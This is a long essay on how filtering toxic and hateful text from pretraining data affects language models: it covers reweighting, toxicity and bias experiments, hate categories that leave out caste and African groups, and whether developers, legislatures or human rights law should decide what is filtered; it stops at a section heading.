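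To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered model produced almost only images of men.

The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suggested that the web may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of women, or that the classifiers may have been biased. It did not establish how much each contributed.

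OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose half the images in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50 percent of the cat images and 75 percent of the dog images. Cats then make up two-thirds of the remaining images. Counting each remaining dog image twice gives cats and dogs equal weight in training.

Real images don't come sorted into cats and dogs, so the company trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. The weight of an image *x* was:

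*w*(*x*) = *P*(unfiltered | *x*) / *P*(filtered | *x*)

If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so the model should learn four times as much from each. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of images the filter had made scarce.

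After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 percent of their original values. The filtered model's pictures also became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias.

A developer could reweight text in the same way, since the arithmetic isn't specific to pictures. But reweighting restores quantity without restoring variety. If a word list removes every page on breast cancer screening, giving extra weight to other pages about women won't teach a model about screening. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company later addressed the cause by making its filters for the next version less selective, which enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against drawing women.

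### What a language model loses with the toxic text

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) each to measure how data choices affect the resulting model. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective and removed those that scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

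The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the fewest toxic continuations when given prompts designed to elicit them, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic text. The models trained with the inverse filter were the best at recognising it on every dataset tested. The researchers trained each model further on labelled examples of the recognition task before testing it, but this did not make up for the abuse missing from pretraining.

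Filtering also affected tasks unrelated to abuse. The table shows the average change in scores on a large set of question-answering tests, compared with a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
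| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

The losses are modest, and Longpre and colleagues say they may simply reflect having less text. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept 73 percent of C4 raised the average by 1.2 percent. The same filter also made the models more likely to produce toxic text.

The choice of sources can matter as much as a toxicity filter. Leaving out books, about 7 percent of another corpus, lowered the models' score for producing toxic text by 6.2 percent and their recognition of it by 1.3 percent. Leaving out Wikipedia, only 2 percent of the corpus, raised the score for producing toxic text by 4.2 percent.

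One weakness of the study is that it used Perspective both to select the text to remove and to score the models' output. A model trained on less of the text that Perspective rates as toxic will produce less of it. The study therefore provides little evidence about politely worded hatred, which Perspective tends to miss in both the training data and the output.

### Deleting and adding abuse in measured amounts

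*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) studied small models trained on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Classifiers marked 3.39 percent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model with these sentences deleted and another with the same number of harmless sentences deleted, which helps separate the effect of losing abuse from the effect of losing text.

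Both deletions slightly reduced the models' language ability, by similar amounts, but only deleting toxic sentences substantially reduced bias. The bias tests give a model two versions of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and measure how often the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. In this case, the loss of ability came from having less text, and the reduction in bias came from removing abuse specifically.

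This is the clearest evidence for filtering, but its scope is limited. The models fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation. Trhlik and colleagues present them as a cheap way to find promising methods, which then need testing on larger models. The researchers also measured bias straight after pretraining, before the kind of safety training that commercial models receive.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after that training. They held the amount of C4 text constant and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, up to 25 percent of the total. For each mixture, they trained a one-billion-parameter model twice to reduce the influence of chance. They then applied several common methods for reducing toxicity.

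The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic. They come from prompts about 13 demographic groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
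| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but after every correction it was less toxic. The difference was slight with further training on good answers and very large with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. Weak steering avoided most of that damage and still more than halved the toxicity score relative to the C4 model.

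Li and colleagues explain the result by the way a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to hold them, so the directions overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here each *v* is a direction with length 1. When entanglement is 0, a developer can change one concept without disturbing the others, and when it is 1, the concept can't be separated from at least one of them. In a toy model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little abuse will store it mixed up with unrelated ideas,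 and pushing the model away from abuse will damage those ideas too.

Measurements of the larger models fit this account. A simple classifier using a model's internal activity could detect toxic text slightly more accurately if the training data had included 4chan, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper's claim to give a definitive answer on whether developers should filter toxic text goes too far. Adding a forum to C4 is not the same as leaving the web unfiltered. The 10 percent dose was also well above the 2.1 to 4.1 percent of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues estimated for web collections, although a 5 percent dose helped too. Above 10 percent, the benefit from steering began to shrink. The toxicity scores again came from Perspective.

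### Corrections can repeat the filter's mistakes

Keeping the text doesn't guarantee the finished model will handle it well. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four corrections to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after pretraining. All four relied on Jigsaw's labelled comments.

The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method raised perplexity to 2.1 times its original value on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and to 4.3 times on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Uncorrected GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, widened that gap to almost 400 times. Few developers would use such an extreme setting,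 but strengthening the milder methods also widened the gap.

Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets to complete, and crowdworkers noticed the difference in what the models wrote. All the corrected models were more likely to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English.

The cause was the labels, which had the dialect bias described earlier. Jigsaw's raters had also given the toxic label unusually often to comments that mentioned minorities, partly because abusers target minorities. A pretraining filter that learns from the same comments can delete pages because of the same biases. GPT-2 and these methods are old, and current models probably do much better. But a developer who corrects the model later instead of filtering its data still has to ask who labelled the examples.

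### Filtering first or correcting later

The case for filtering depends mainly on how a model behaves when nothing else restrains it. People who download a model straight after pretraining get it in that state. Longpre's and Li's experiments both found that such models write more abuse when trained on more of it, and Trhlik's found that they prefer stereotypes more often. Li and colleagues also cite research suggesting that common methods of correcting a model bypass its ability to produce abuse without removing it.

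OpenAI also justified its strict filtering thresholds for DALL·E 2 by arguing that a developer can always teach a model more later, but that making a model forget is much harder. The difficulty of forgetting is widely accepted. But Longpre's results count against the claim that a model can always be taught later, at least for recognising abuse, since further training on labelled examples did not close the gap.

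The case for keeping the text assumes that the developer will correct the model before anyone uses it. Li's experiment supports the case most directly because it compared models after correction. Longpre's results on recognition matter especially to anyone who wants to use a model for moderation, where it has to identify abuse it would never write. The audits of C4 and Common Crawl add another reason, which is that keeping the text also keeps harmless pages about gay people or in African American English that a filter might remove.

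*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether removing discussions of AI from the training data would make a model better behaved. When the researchers had already added text showing AI behaving well, filtering brought only small further gains, and these shrank after later training. This is at most a hint about the effects of filtering abuse, because discussions of AI are a different kind of text.

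If outsiders can retrain an open model, the effect of filtering out abuse probably won't last. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering gave lasting protection against biological knowledge but apparently not against toxicity, perhaps because insulting people takes no special knowledge.

On this evidence, a company that offers only a corrected chatbot has little to gain from removing large amounts of ordinary abuse from its pretraining data, and doing so may make the chatbot harder to correct. A developer who releases an uncorrected model has a better reason to filter. Even then, a high toxicity threshold seems wiser than a low one, since removing the most toxic 2 percent of C4 did not hurt question answering, while removing 39 percent hurt it the most.

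### What outsiders cannot test

All of these results come from open corpora or small models, except for OpenAI's report on its own images. Leading language models are far larger, and their developers don't publish the text they train on, before or after filtering. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list only because they could build the corpus with and without it. Nobody outside Google can do that for Gemini or know whether its filters remove more text about women than about men.

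The size of the model and its training data may also change the results. Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right amount of toxic text by experiment, because 10 percent suited their small model and may not suit others. A training set of trillions of words will still contain plenty of abuse even if a filter catches most of it, so the advantage they found might disappear, though it might also grow. Testing this would require training large models twice, which few organisations can afford.

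Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would work poorly for the groups whose text the word list had removed. This is plausible, but none of the text experiments tested it. Longpre and colleagues filtered the pretraining data and measured abuse and question answering, but they didn't check whether the model became worse at African American English. Xu and colleagues did measure dialects, but they corrected a finished model instead of filtering its pretraining data.

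Companies could answer part of the question without releasing any data. OpenAI counted the words in its captions before and after filtering, which took only a few minutes of computing, and published the result while keeping the images private.

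## Groups and harms the lists leave out

Comparing a corpus before and after filtering shows what the filter removed, but it doesn't identify harmful text that stayed because the taxonomy omitted that kind of harm.

When a filter keeps a page that attacks a group, the taxonomy has an omission if a careful reader applying it as written would also keep the page. Otherwise, the filter has made a mistake. Failures to filter out hatred of disabled people are mostly mistakes, because many taxonomies name disability. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that researchers have studied such hatred relatively little and that classifiers recognise it poorly. More labelled examples would help classifiers recognise it. For a group that the taxonomy doesn't name, more examples could make the filter worse, because annotators who follow the taxonomy would label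 attacks on the group as harmless and the classifier would learn to keep them.

Vague wording, such as AILuminate's "sensitive, personal characteristics", makes it unclear which groups are covered. An annotator who has never heard of a group is unlikely to count it as covered.

### Where the rules name caste

The traditional caste hierarchy has four orders, from Brahmins down to Shudras (labourers), with Dalits outside and below them. Few laws outside India name caste. Seattle added it to its anti-discrimination law in 2023. California's legislature passed a similar bill that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the law already covered caste.

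Some companies have gone further than most legislatures by naming caste. Meta and OpenAI name it in their content rules, and Nvidia does so in *Aegis2.0* (2025), its taxonomy for checking chatbots. Academic definitions often leave caste out. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) presents Facebook's wording alongside definitions from 2012 and 2021 whose only examples are ethnic origin, religion, gender and sexual orientation.

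AILuminate probably leaves out caste because of the lists its makers consulted. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the trial version based its protected characteristics on lists from the US federal employment regulator, the California Senate and Acas, a British workplace advice body. Lee and Lee point out in *Towards Safe and Ethical AI* that this version was meant for English-speaking users in Western Europe or North America. The lists were a reasonable choice for those users, but other developers have since adopted MLCommons' categories for users elsewhere.

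Shutterstock's word list and Jigsaw's labels, the best-known sources for pretraining filters, have no category for caste. Udagawa and colleagues' list of protected attributes also omits caste, though it includes vegans, infertile people and the rich. Udagawa and colleagues took the classes in their list from the diversity policies of several international companies.

### What tests of caste bias have found

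Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested 11 models with questions that hint at a person's group instead of naming it. A prompt might mention that Person A wears a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, describe an incident involving Person A and Person B, and ask which of them behaved badly. If the prompt doesn't contain the answer, the only correct reply is that nobody can tell. The bias score for such questions is:

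*S* = (1 − *A*)(2*s* − 1)

Here *A* is the share of questions on which the model correctly declines to choose, and *s* is the share of its other answers that fit the stereotype. A score of 0 means no consistent bias, and 1 means the model always chooses the stereotype. A model scores 0.60, the average for caste among the eight open models, if it guesses on 80 percent of the questions and follows the stereotype in 87.5 percent of those guesses.

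| Trait | Score with no help | Score with a fairness instruction and five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Wealth or poverty | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Region | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The comparison between rows is rough, because the caste questions came from a different benchmark and only ten people in India checked the caste hints. But caste also stood out when the prompt stated the group openly. Most biases nearly vanished, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B still scored 0.48 on caste and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.41. This pattern would make sense if developers had trained their models to be careful about race and gender but had forgotten caste. Both companies name caste in their content rules, so naming a group there evidently doesn't ensure that the people who train the models pay attention to it.

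In *Sima AIunty* (2026), Naik, Kar and colleagues asked five families of models to rate profiles from an Indian matrimonial site on social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30 percent higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between castes in the hierarchy grew, with an additional penalty for Dalits. However, the prompts asked each model to judge as a bride or groom of a given caste would. A 2012 survey also found that only about 5 percent of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a model that rated every match as equally acceptable to Indian society would be wrong. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models have learned the caste hierarchy in detail than that they would apply it without being asked.

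A smaller audit suggests that they sometimes do. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes asking Grok, Gemini and Claude to name a person doing manual scavenging, the outlawed but persistent practice of clearing human waste by hand. Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", a surname linked to communities long forced into that work, and none of the three objected to the question. Asked to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher", Gemini deleted the word "Dalit". These are single answers to a few prompts, so they show that such responses can occur but not how often they do.

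No published experiment has compared models trained with and without caste abuse in their corpus, so none of this proves that pretraining filters cause caste bias.

### Groups that fall between categories

Many groups are neither clearly listed nor clearly left out. The best evidence comes from *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), in which native speakers labeled tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. They also marked the target of each hateful tweet as ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or "other".

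Migrants have no category of their own in that scheme. One isiZulu tweet warned dark-skinned people who like foreigners' films to stay away from eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban, and the annotators put it under ethnicity. They did catch the tweet, but a developer using the data can't count attacks on migrants separately, and so wouldn't notice if a classifier missed most of them. *HateXScore* (2026) does list migrants separately, with words such as "refugee", "asylum seeker" and "stateless". Its category also covers hatred of people for being refugees, which a rule about nationality may not.

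Recognising attacks on local groups depends even more on what annotators know. A Somali tweet asked how a member of the Jareer dared to support somebody's political move. The Jareer are a minority who face discrimination in Somalia, and the annotators recognised the tweet as an ethnic attack. A reader who had never heard of them would take it for an argument about politics.

In parts of eastern and southern Africa, attackers have killed people with albinism for their body parts, which some people believe bring luck or wealth. A text can spread this belief without insulting anybody, so it may not look like hatred. The categories "disability", "colour" and "health" could each cover albinism if an annotator made the connection. Eight of the 15 languages in AfriHate have no tweets labelled as hatred of disabled people. Swahili has the most, with 112, but the published counts don't separate albinism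 from other conditions.

A taxonomy printed in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) treats poverty inconsistently. It gives homeless people as an example of a group that hate speech can target, but its definition of a protected characteristic includes caste and not class. An annotator could follow either passage. Models also treat poverty inconsistently. In the tests by Vedula and colleagues, the open models' average bias on wealth and poverty was 0.03 when the prompt stated a person's status and 0.43 when it only hinted at it.

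Few speech laws list language as a protected characteristic, and even fewer list dialect. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than writers of standard American English, although the prompts never mentioned race. C4's word list removed pages that seemed to be in this dialect at an unusually high rate. A filter can therefore delete a group's writing while keeping politely worded articles that call the group's speech ignorant.

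A keyword list for race can leave out Indigenous peoples even though the legal term covers them. A court would normally treat hatred of Māori or Native Americans as racial hatred, but the race and ethnicity list that Udagawa and colleagues used has only seven keywords: African, Arab, Asian, black, Hispanic, Latino and white. A program that searches for those words won't find a sentence about Māori, so it can't check how the sentence portrays them.

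### Languages without labelled data

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and AfriHate covers 15 of them. For a language without labelled examples of abuse, a developer can keep the abuse in the training data, exclude the language, or use a taxonomy and classifier made for another language.

Borrowing gives uneven results. The best small classifier that Muhammad and colleagues trained on their labels had an average F1 score of 78 out of 100. GPT-4o scored about 62 when given only definitions of the three labels. With 20 examples, it averaged about 71, but scored 85 for Swahili and 58 for Hausa. Newer models would presumably do better, though the differences between languages may persist because models learn from the text available in each language.

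Meaning also varies within a language. The word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so translating it as "friend" is often right but sometimes erases the abuse. Some Hindi slurs for Dalits are also the names of trades. A translation might turn one into "sweeper" or "cobbler", which an English classifier would not flag.

Native annotators may still be using categories from elsewhere. Two volunteers for each of seven Indian languages labelled data for *UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025), but they used the categories of Llama Guard 3, an American model. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, combines several datasets and fits their labels to MLCommons' categories. Two categories from one of those datasets, "insult" and "unfairness and discrimination", both became "hate". A shared scheme makes results comparable, but merging these categories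 widens the definition of hate and hides any distinction the original annotators made between them.

Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, starts with the people who face the abuse. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes how Tattle built a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Contributors recorded how severe each slur was, whether people also used it casually and what it targeted, including caste, class and political affiliation. Shutterstock's list has none of this information. For MLCommons, Tattle also brought together 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to write 2,000 Hindi test prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons had let its main suppliers use machine translation with human revision.

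Tattle's approach is slow, and even good local data may not suit a pretraining filter. Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on AfriHate for automated removal, because false alarms are likely, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results. A pretraining filter removes text automatically, and nobody could check its decisions on millions of pages.

### Harms that no single document contains

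Most pretraining filters check one document or sentence at a time, so they can't detect a harm that exists only in the collection as a whole.

Stereotypes often work this way. Udagawa and colleagues give the example of a news report about a protest against racist white police officers. One such report is accurate and harmless, but a corpus that shows white people mainly as racists would teach a model a stereotype. In their sample of Common Crawl, more than 20 percent of sentences about white people portrayed them negatively. The researchers discarded negative sentences until they made up no more than 1 percent of the sentences about any group, which cut the association between Arabs and the word "terrorist" to 46 percent of its earlier level. They didn't train a language model on the filtered text. Somebody would also have to decide how much negative text about a group to allow, and a limit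 of 1 percent would discard many truthful reports.

A stereotype can even be flattering. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate asked Gemini for stories about successful Indian entrepreneurs with different surnames. The entrepreneur with a Dalit surname ran a sustainable packaging company that created opportunities for marginalised women. The entrepreneur with an upper-caste surname founded a health technology firm with venture capital and appeared on "30 Under 30" lists. No reasonable taxonomy would prohibit either story, and the pattern becomes visible only when many stories are compared.

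A group's absence from the record is even harder for a filter to address, because there is no page to remove. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states and compared the characters with census figures. In stories about deaths in Uttar Pradesh, the share of characters from castes outside the official disadvantaged categories was 57 percentage points higher than those castes' share of the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story sometimes reduced the imbalance and sometimes reversed it. Muslims, 14 percent of India's population, hardly appeared. Stories that included tribal people often called them "Tribal" without naming a particular tribe.

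Seth and colleagues doubt that missing data explains all this, because the web contains plenty of text about Indian Muslims. They suggest that a model tends to produce the most likely continuation, so a group that is moderately more common in the data can make up almost all of the output. This is a conjecture, because they couldn't inspect the training data. If it is right, adding text about a minority might not be enough to make it visible in the output, and a filter that removed a modest share of such text could reduce the minority's presence there by a larger share.

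False history can also cause harm without directly insulting anyone. South African schoolbooks under apartheid taught that white settlers and black farmers had reached an empty country at about the same time. Archaeologists have found that black farming communities had lived there for more than a thousand years before the settlers came. The schoolbooks' claim helped justify denying land and political rights to most of the population.

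AILuminate has no category for false history. Its defamation rule, as Ghosh and colleagues describe it, protects the reputations of living people and expressly permits damaging falsehoods about anyone who has been dead for at least 25 years. Its hate rule would apply only if the false history demeaned the people it described. This limit is defensible, because a developer who removed every disputed account of the past would need an official version of history to check against. Keeping the old schoolbooks in the corpus alongside the archaeology is probably a better safeguard than removing them.

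### The case against longer lists

Adding categories could address these omissions, but each addition makes "hate" less precise. The list drawn from diversity policies protects vegans and the rich, which makes sense for an employer who wants to treat staff fairly. But a hate filter that did the same would put jokes about billionaires in the same category as calls for ethnic cleansing.

*Aegis2.0* defines harm broadly. It prohibits text that is "distasteful, offensive, or hateful" and causes others to feel grief, anger or fear, which could describe much war reporting. It also prohibits discussing prejudice towards groups protected by the law of Germany, the UK, the US "or any other country", but allows discussion of discrimination. An annotator would struggle to apply these last two rules to a history of segregation.

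Adding categories also removes more harmless text. Attacks on any one newly listed group are likely to be rare in a web corpus, and the rarer the attacks, the larger the share of a classifier's removals that are mistakes. A filter for caste hatred could delete Dalit memoirs. *IndicGuard* (2026), which describes a model that checks text in Indian languages for harms including caste discrimination, warns that safety systems can suppress political debate, satire, scholarship and minority voices.

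Longer lists of harms can also serve censorship. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, DeepSeek's policies covered more categories of risk than any other company's, but the extra coverage included political offences such as "undermining national unity", which the paper links to censorship. This is a good argument against measuring safety by the number of categories, but a weaker one against naming caste or albinism, because those categories protect people who can be attacked rather than a government from its critics.

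Political opinion is a harder case because it concerns both people and power. Politics was the most common target of hate in five of AfriHate's languages: Amharic, Kinyarwanda, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The researchers searched for tweets with chosen keywords, so these counts don't measure how common such hatred is. But four of the five languages are widely spoken in Ethiopia or Somalia, where political loyalties overlap with ethnic or clan loyalties, and Kinyarwanda is the main language of Rwanda.

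Two of the tweets show what a category for politics would catch. One, in Twi, called members of a Ghanaian party and "the Ewe people" in it animals. The other, in Yoruba, said roughly that everyone in a Nigerian party was unfortunate. The annotators labelled both as hateful. An ethnicity rule would already cover the first, because it dehumanises an ethnic group along with a party. The second is the sort of thing voters everywhere say about politicians. But leaving out political opinion altogether could miss attacks on an ethnic group, because a party's name can stand for a people. During the war in Tigray, some Ethiopians used a nickname for the region's ruling party to refer to Tigrayans in general. A narrow rule against dehumanising people or urging violence against them for their politics would cover such cases and keep the Yoruba tweet in the data.

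Writing against caste shows why religion needs a similar distinction between attacking believers and criticising their beliefs. B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit lawyer who later led the drafting of India's constitution, wrote *Annihilation of Caste* in 1936 as a speech to Hindu reformers. He argued that caste rested on the authority of Hindu scripture and that Hindus would have to reject that authority to end it. The organisers found the text too offensive and cancelled the event, so he published it himself. A filter with a category for offending religious feelings could remove one of the most important works against caste, even if its taxonomy also protected Dalits. A rule limited to hatred of believers should keep it, though annotators might disagree about a few pages because Ambedkar is harsh about Brahmins as well as scripture.

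## Who has a claim to decide

The reformers who cancelled Ambedkar's speech had an obvious right to choose what people said at their own meeting. Nobody has such an obvious right to choose what a language model learns from, since the model may have users in almost every country and few of them will hear about its filter. Developers make the choice now, but legislatures, human rights bodies, industry associations, the communities under attack and the general public all have arguments for taking over some of it.

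### Developers

The case for letting developers decide rests on three premises. Choosing what goes into a product is part of making it, as it is for a newspaper. The developer also has to answer for the result to its customers and sometimes in court. And nobody else knows how accurate its classifiers are or how much text it can spare. Google assumes this right to choose when it writes that it filtered Gemini's data "based on our policies". In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) defends a limited version of this view for social media. She argues that platforms would soon be unusable if they could not remove lawful spam and pornography, and that it may be better for companies to try different rules than for all of them to follow the same ones.

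Critics object that a company can change its definition whenever its interests change. Meta published its new hateful conduct policy on 7 January 2025, and it took effect the same day. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compared the old and new versions using Open Terms Archive, which records changes to companies' terms. Besides the changes described earlier, Meta dropped bans on comparing protected groups to filth, faeces or disease. *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (Axios, 2025) reported that these changes troubled some experts more than Meta's decision to end third-party fact-checking, which got most of the attention.

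Meta also deleted its reason for having the policy. According to Fortune (2025), the old version said that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may sometimes promote offline violence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the new rules by saying that restrictions on subjects like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" and by pointing to the recent elections. Neither reason concerns whether the speech does harm. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, particularly by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. That April, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, said the company had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about whether it had first studied their effect on human rights.

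Defenders of private control can reply that dissatisfied users are free to leave, and that a government with power over training data would be more dangerous than any company. That danger is real, but private control doesn't remove it, because a government can pressure a company to change its rules without passing a law that anyone could challenge in court. CNN (2025) reported that Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, said his past threats against Zuckerberg had "probably" led to the changes at Meta. Trump had an obvious reason to claim credit, so his remark doesn't establish Meta's motive.

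A sudden change like this would take effect more slowly in a pretraining filter, because models the company had already trained would keep the old definition. It would also be much harder to detect. Schneider could compare Meta's policies line by line because Meta publishes them, but if a developer dropped the same protections from its filter between one model and the next, outsiders would have no text to compare.

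### National legislatures

One argument for letting legislatures decide is that voters can remove lawmakers but not a company's policy team. Another is that limits on speech are public decisions about which societies reasonably disagree, so each society should set its own limits through the people it elects. In a 2006 book that Douek quotes, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu saw little to recommend "a single global rule for Internet speech", because differences between countries reflect their history, culture and tastes.

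This works fairly well for websites, since a company can show different pages in different countries. Meta's new policy included a link for European users to request the removal of illegal posts. Schneider notes that several kinds of speech Meta had just allowed were illegal in most of Europe. A developer can't do the same with a pretraining filter, because removing a page from the corpus affects every user of the model. If ten countries each banned a different 1 percent of web pages, a developer who obeyed all ten would lose 10 percent of them. A student in Kenya would then use a model trained without those pages, even if Kenya had banned none of them.

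Legislatures can avoid much of this problem by regulating the finished product in their own territory, or by regulating how a company decides what to filter instead of what it decides. The EU has taken a small step toward the second approach by requiring companies to describe how they avoided illegal content, whereas China's government wrote the categories itself. Requiring a company to publish its harm taxonomy takes no text away from users abroad, and it gives them information their own government may never have demanded. Except for material that is illegal even to possess, national legislatures therefore have a stronger claim to require disclosure than to dictate the content of a corpus that people elsewhere will depend on.

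### International human rights law

Because national laws conflict, a standard that most countries have already accepted is attractive. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed one for social media companies in 2018. Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, describes his report as a turning point. As Douek presents it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

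1. The rules of large platforms affect people's freedom of expression all over the world.
2. Treaties bind states, but the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business say that companies should respect human rights too.
3. Rules that companies make up for themselves are arbitrary, and no single country's law is suitable for the whole world.
4. Human rights law is the nearest thing to a set of rules that all states have agreed to.
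5. Companies should therefore restrict speech only where their rules would pass the tests of legality, legitimate aim and necessity that apply to states.

Kaye also thought that human rights law would help companies resist governments, because telling an authoritarian ruler that a demand violates his country's treaty obligations is more persuasive than saying that it conflicts with the company's terms of service. Facebook used this argument in 2020 when it said it would challenge Thailand's order to block a million-member group that criticised the king.

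Douek shares Kaye's aims and calls human rights law the "least-worst" option, but she doubts that it would constrain companies much. Her test is whether consulting it would make a platform's lawyer feel compelled to adopt a policy that the lawyer would not have adopted otherwise. A company would reach the same answer without it in easy cases, such as incitement to genocide, and the authorities often disagree in hard ones. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted France's conviction of a Holocaust denier in 1996, then said in 2011 that states should not punish opinions about historical facts. Facebook had refused for years to ban Holocaust denial and could have cited the later view in its defence, but it gave in to public pressure in 2020.

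A second example, closer to pretraining filters, is the automatic check that some platforms run on posts before anyone else can read them. The EU's highest court has ruled that European law allows such filters and may sometimes require them. The American Convention on Human Rights, which covers much of Latin America, forbids restraining speech in advance. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation* (2019), the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin concludes that Article 19 of the ICCPR is compatible with both approaches and so gives a company no basis for choosing between them.

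Douek also worries that companies will adopt the vocabulary of human rights without changing their behaviour. Facebook published four human rights assessments of its effects in developing countries, which together were shorter and shallower than its one civil rights audit for the United States. Researchers who watched Facebook's staff write its content rules did not see them refer to any specific human rights norm.

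Kaye answers that companies can learn from many rulings, including those of regional courts and UN committees, and can depart from international standards if they explain why in advance. This is a good answer about procedure, but it does less to meet Douek's point about substance, because a company that can choose among conflicting rulings and explain its choice still has a great deal of freedom.

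Kaye's approach would place strict requirements on developers who filter pretraining data. Under the legality test, a developer would have to publish its taxonomy clearly enough for a website's owner to predict whether a page would fail the filter. It would also have to name a legitimate aim, such as protecting the rights of others. Wanting a tidier corpus would not count. To show that filtering is necessary, it would have to explain why a milder measure, such as attaching a note to the page or correcting the finished model, would not be enough. Li's experiment with 4chan data suggests that a company offering only a corrected chatbot would struggle to show that filtering out ordinary abuse is necessary.

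The comparison with social media is weak, though, because a platform that deletes a post silences the author there, while a page left out of a corpus stays online. Authors also have no right to make a company train on their work, and some are suing to prevent it. The model's users have a better claim, because Article 19 also protects the freedom to seek and receive information. A teenager who asks a chatbot about gay history and gets a thin answer is worse off, but calling that a violation of her human rights would stretch the law a long way.

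Douek's doubts apply even more strongly to filters than to social media. Human rights law developed through cases about individual speakers, and Kaye wanted companies to find workable ways for users to appeal. A filter makes billions of decisions that nobody can appeal, since hardly anyone knows about them. Its designers have to choose between missing more abuse and removing more harmless text, and Douek finds almost no guidance on that choice in human rights law. She still values companies giving public reasons, if people outside the company can challenge them.

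### Industry standards bodies

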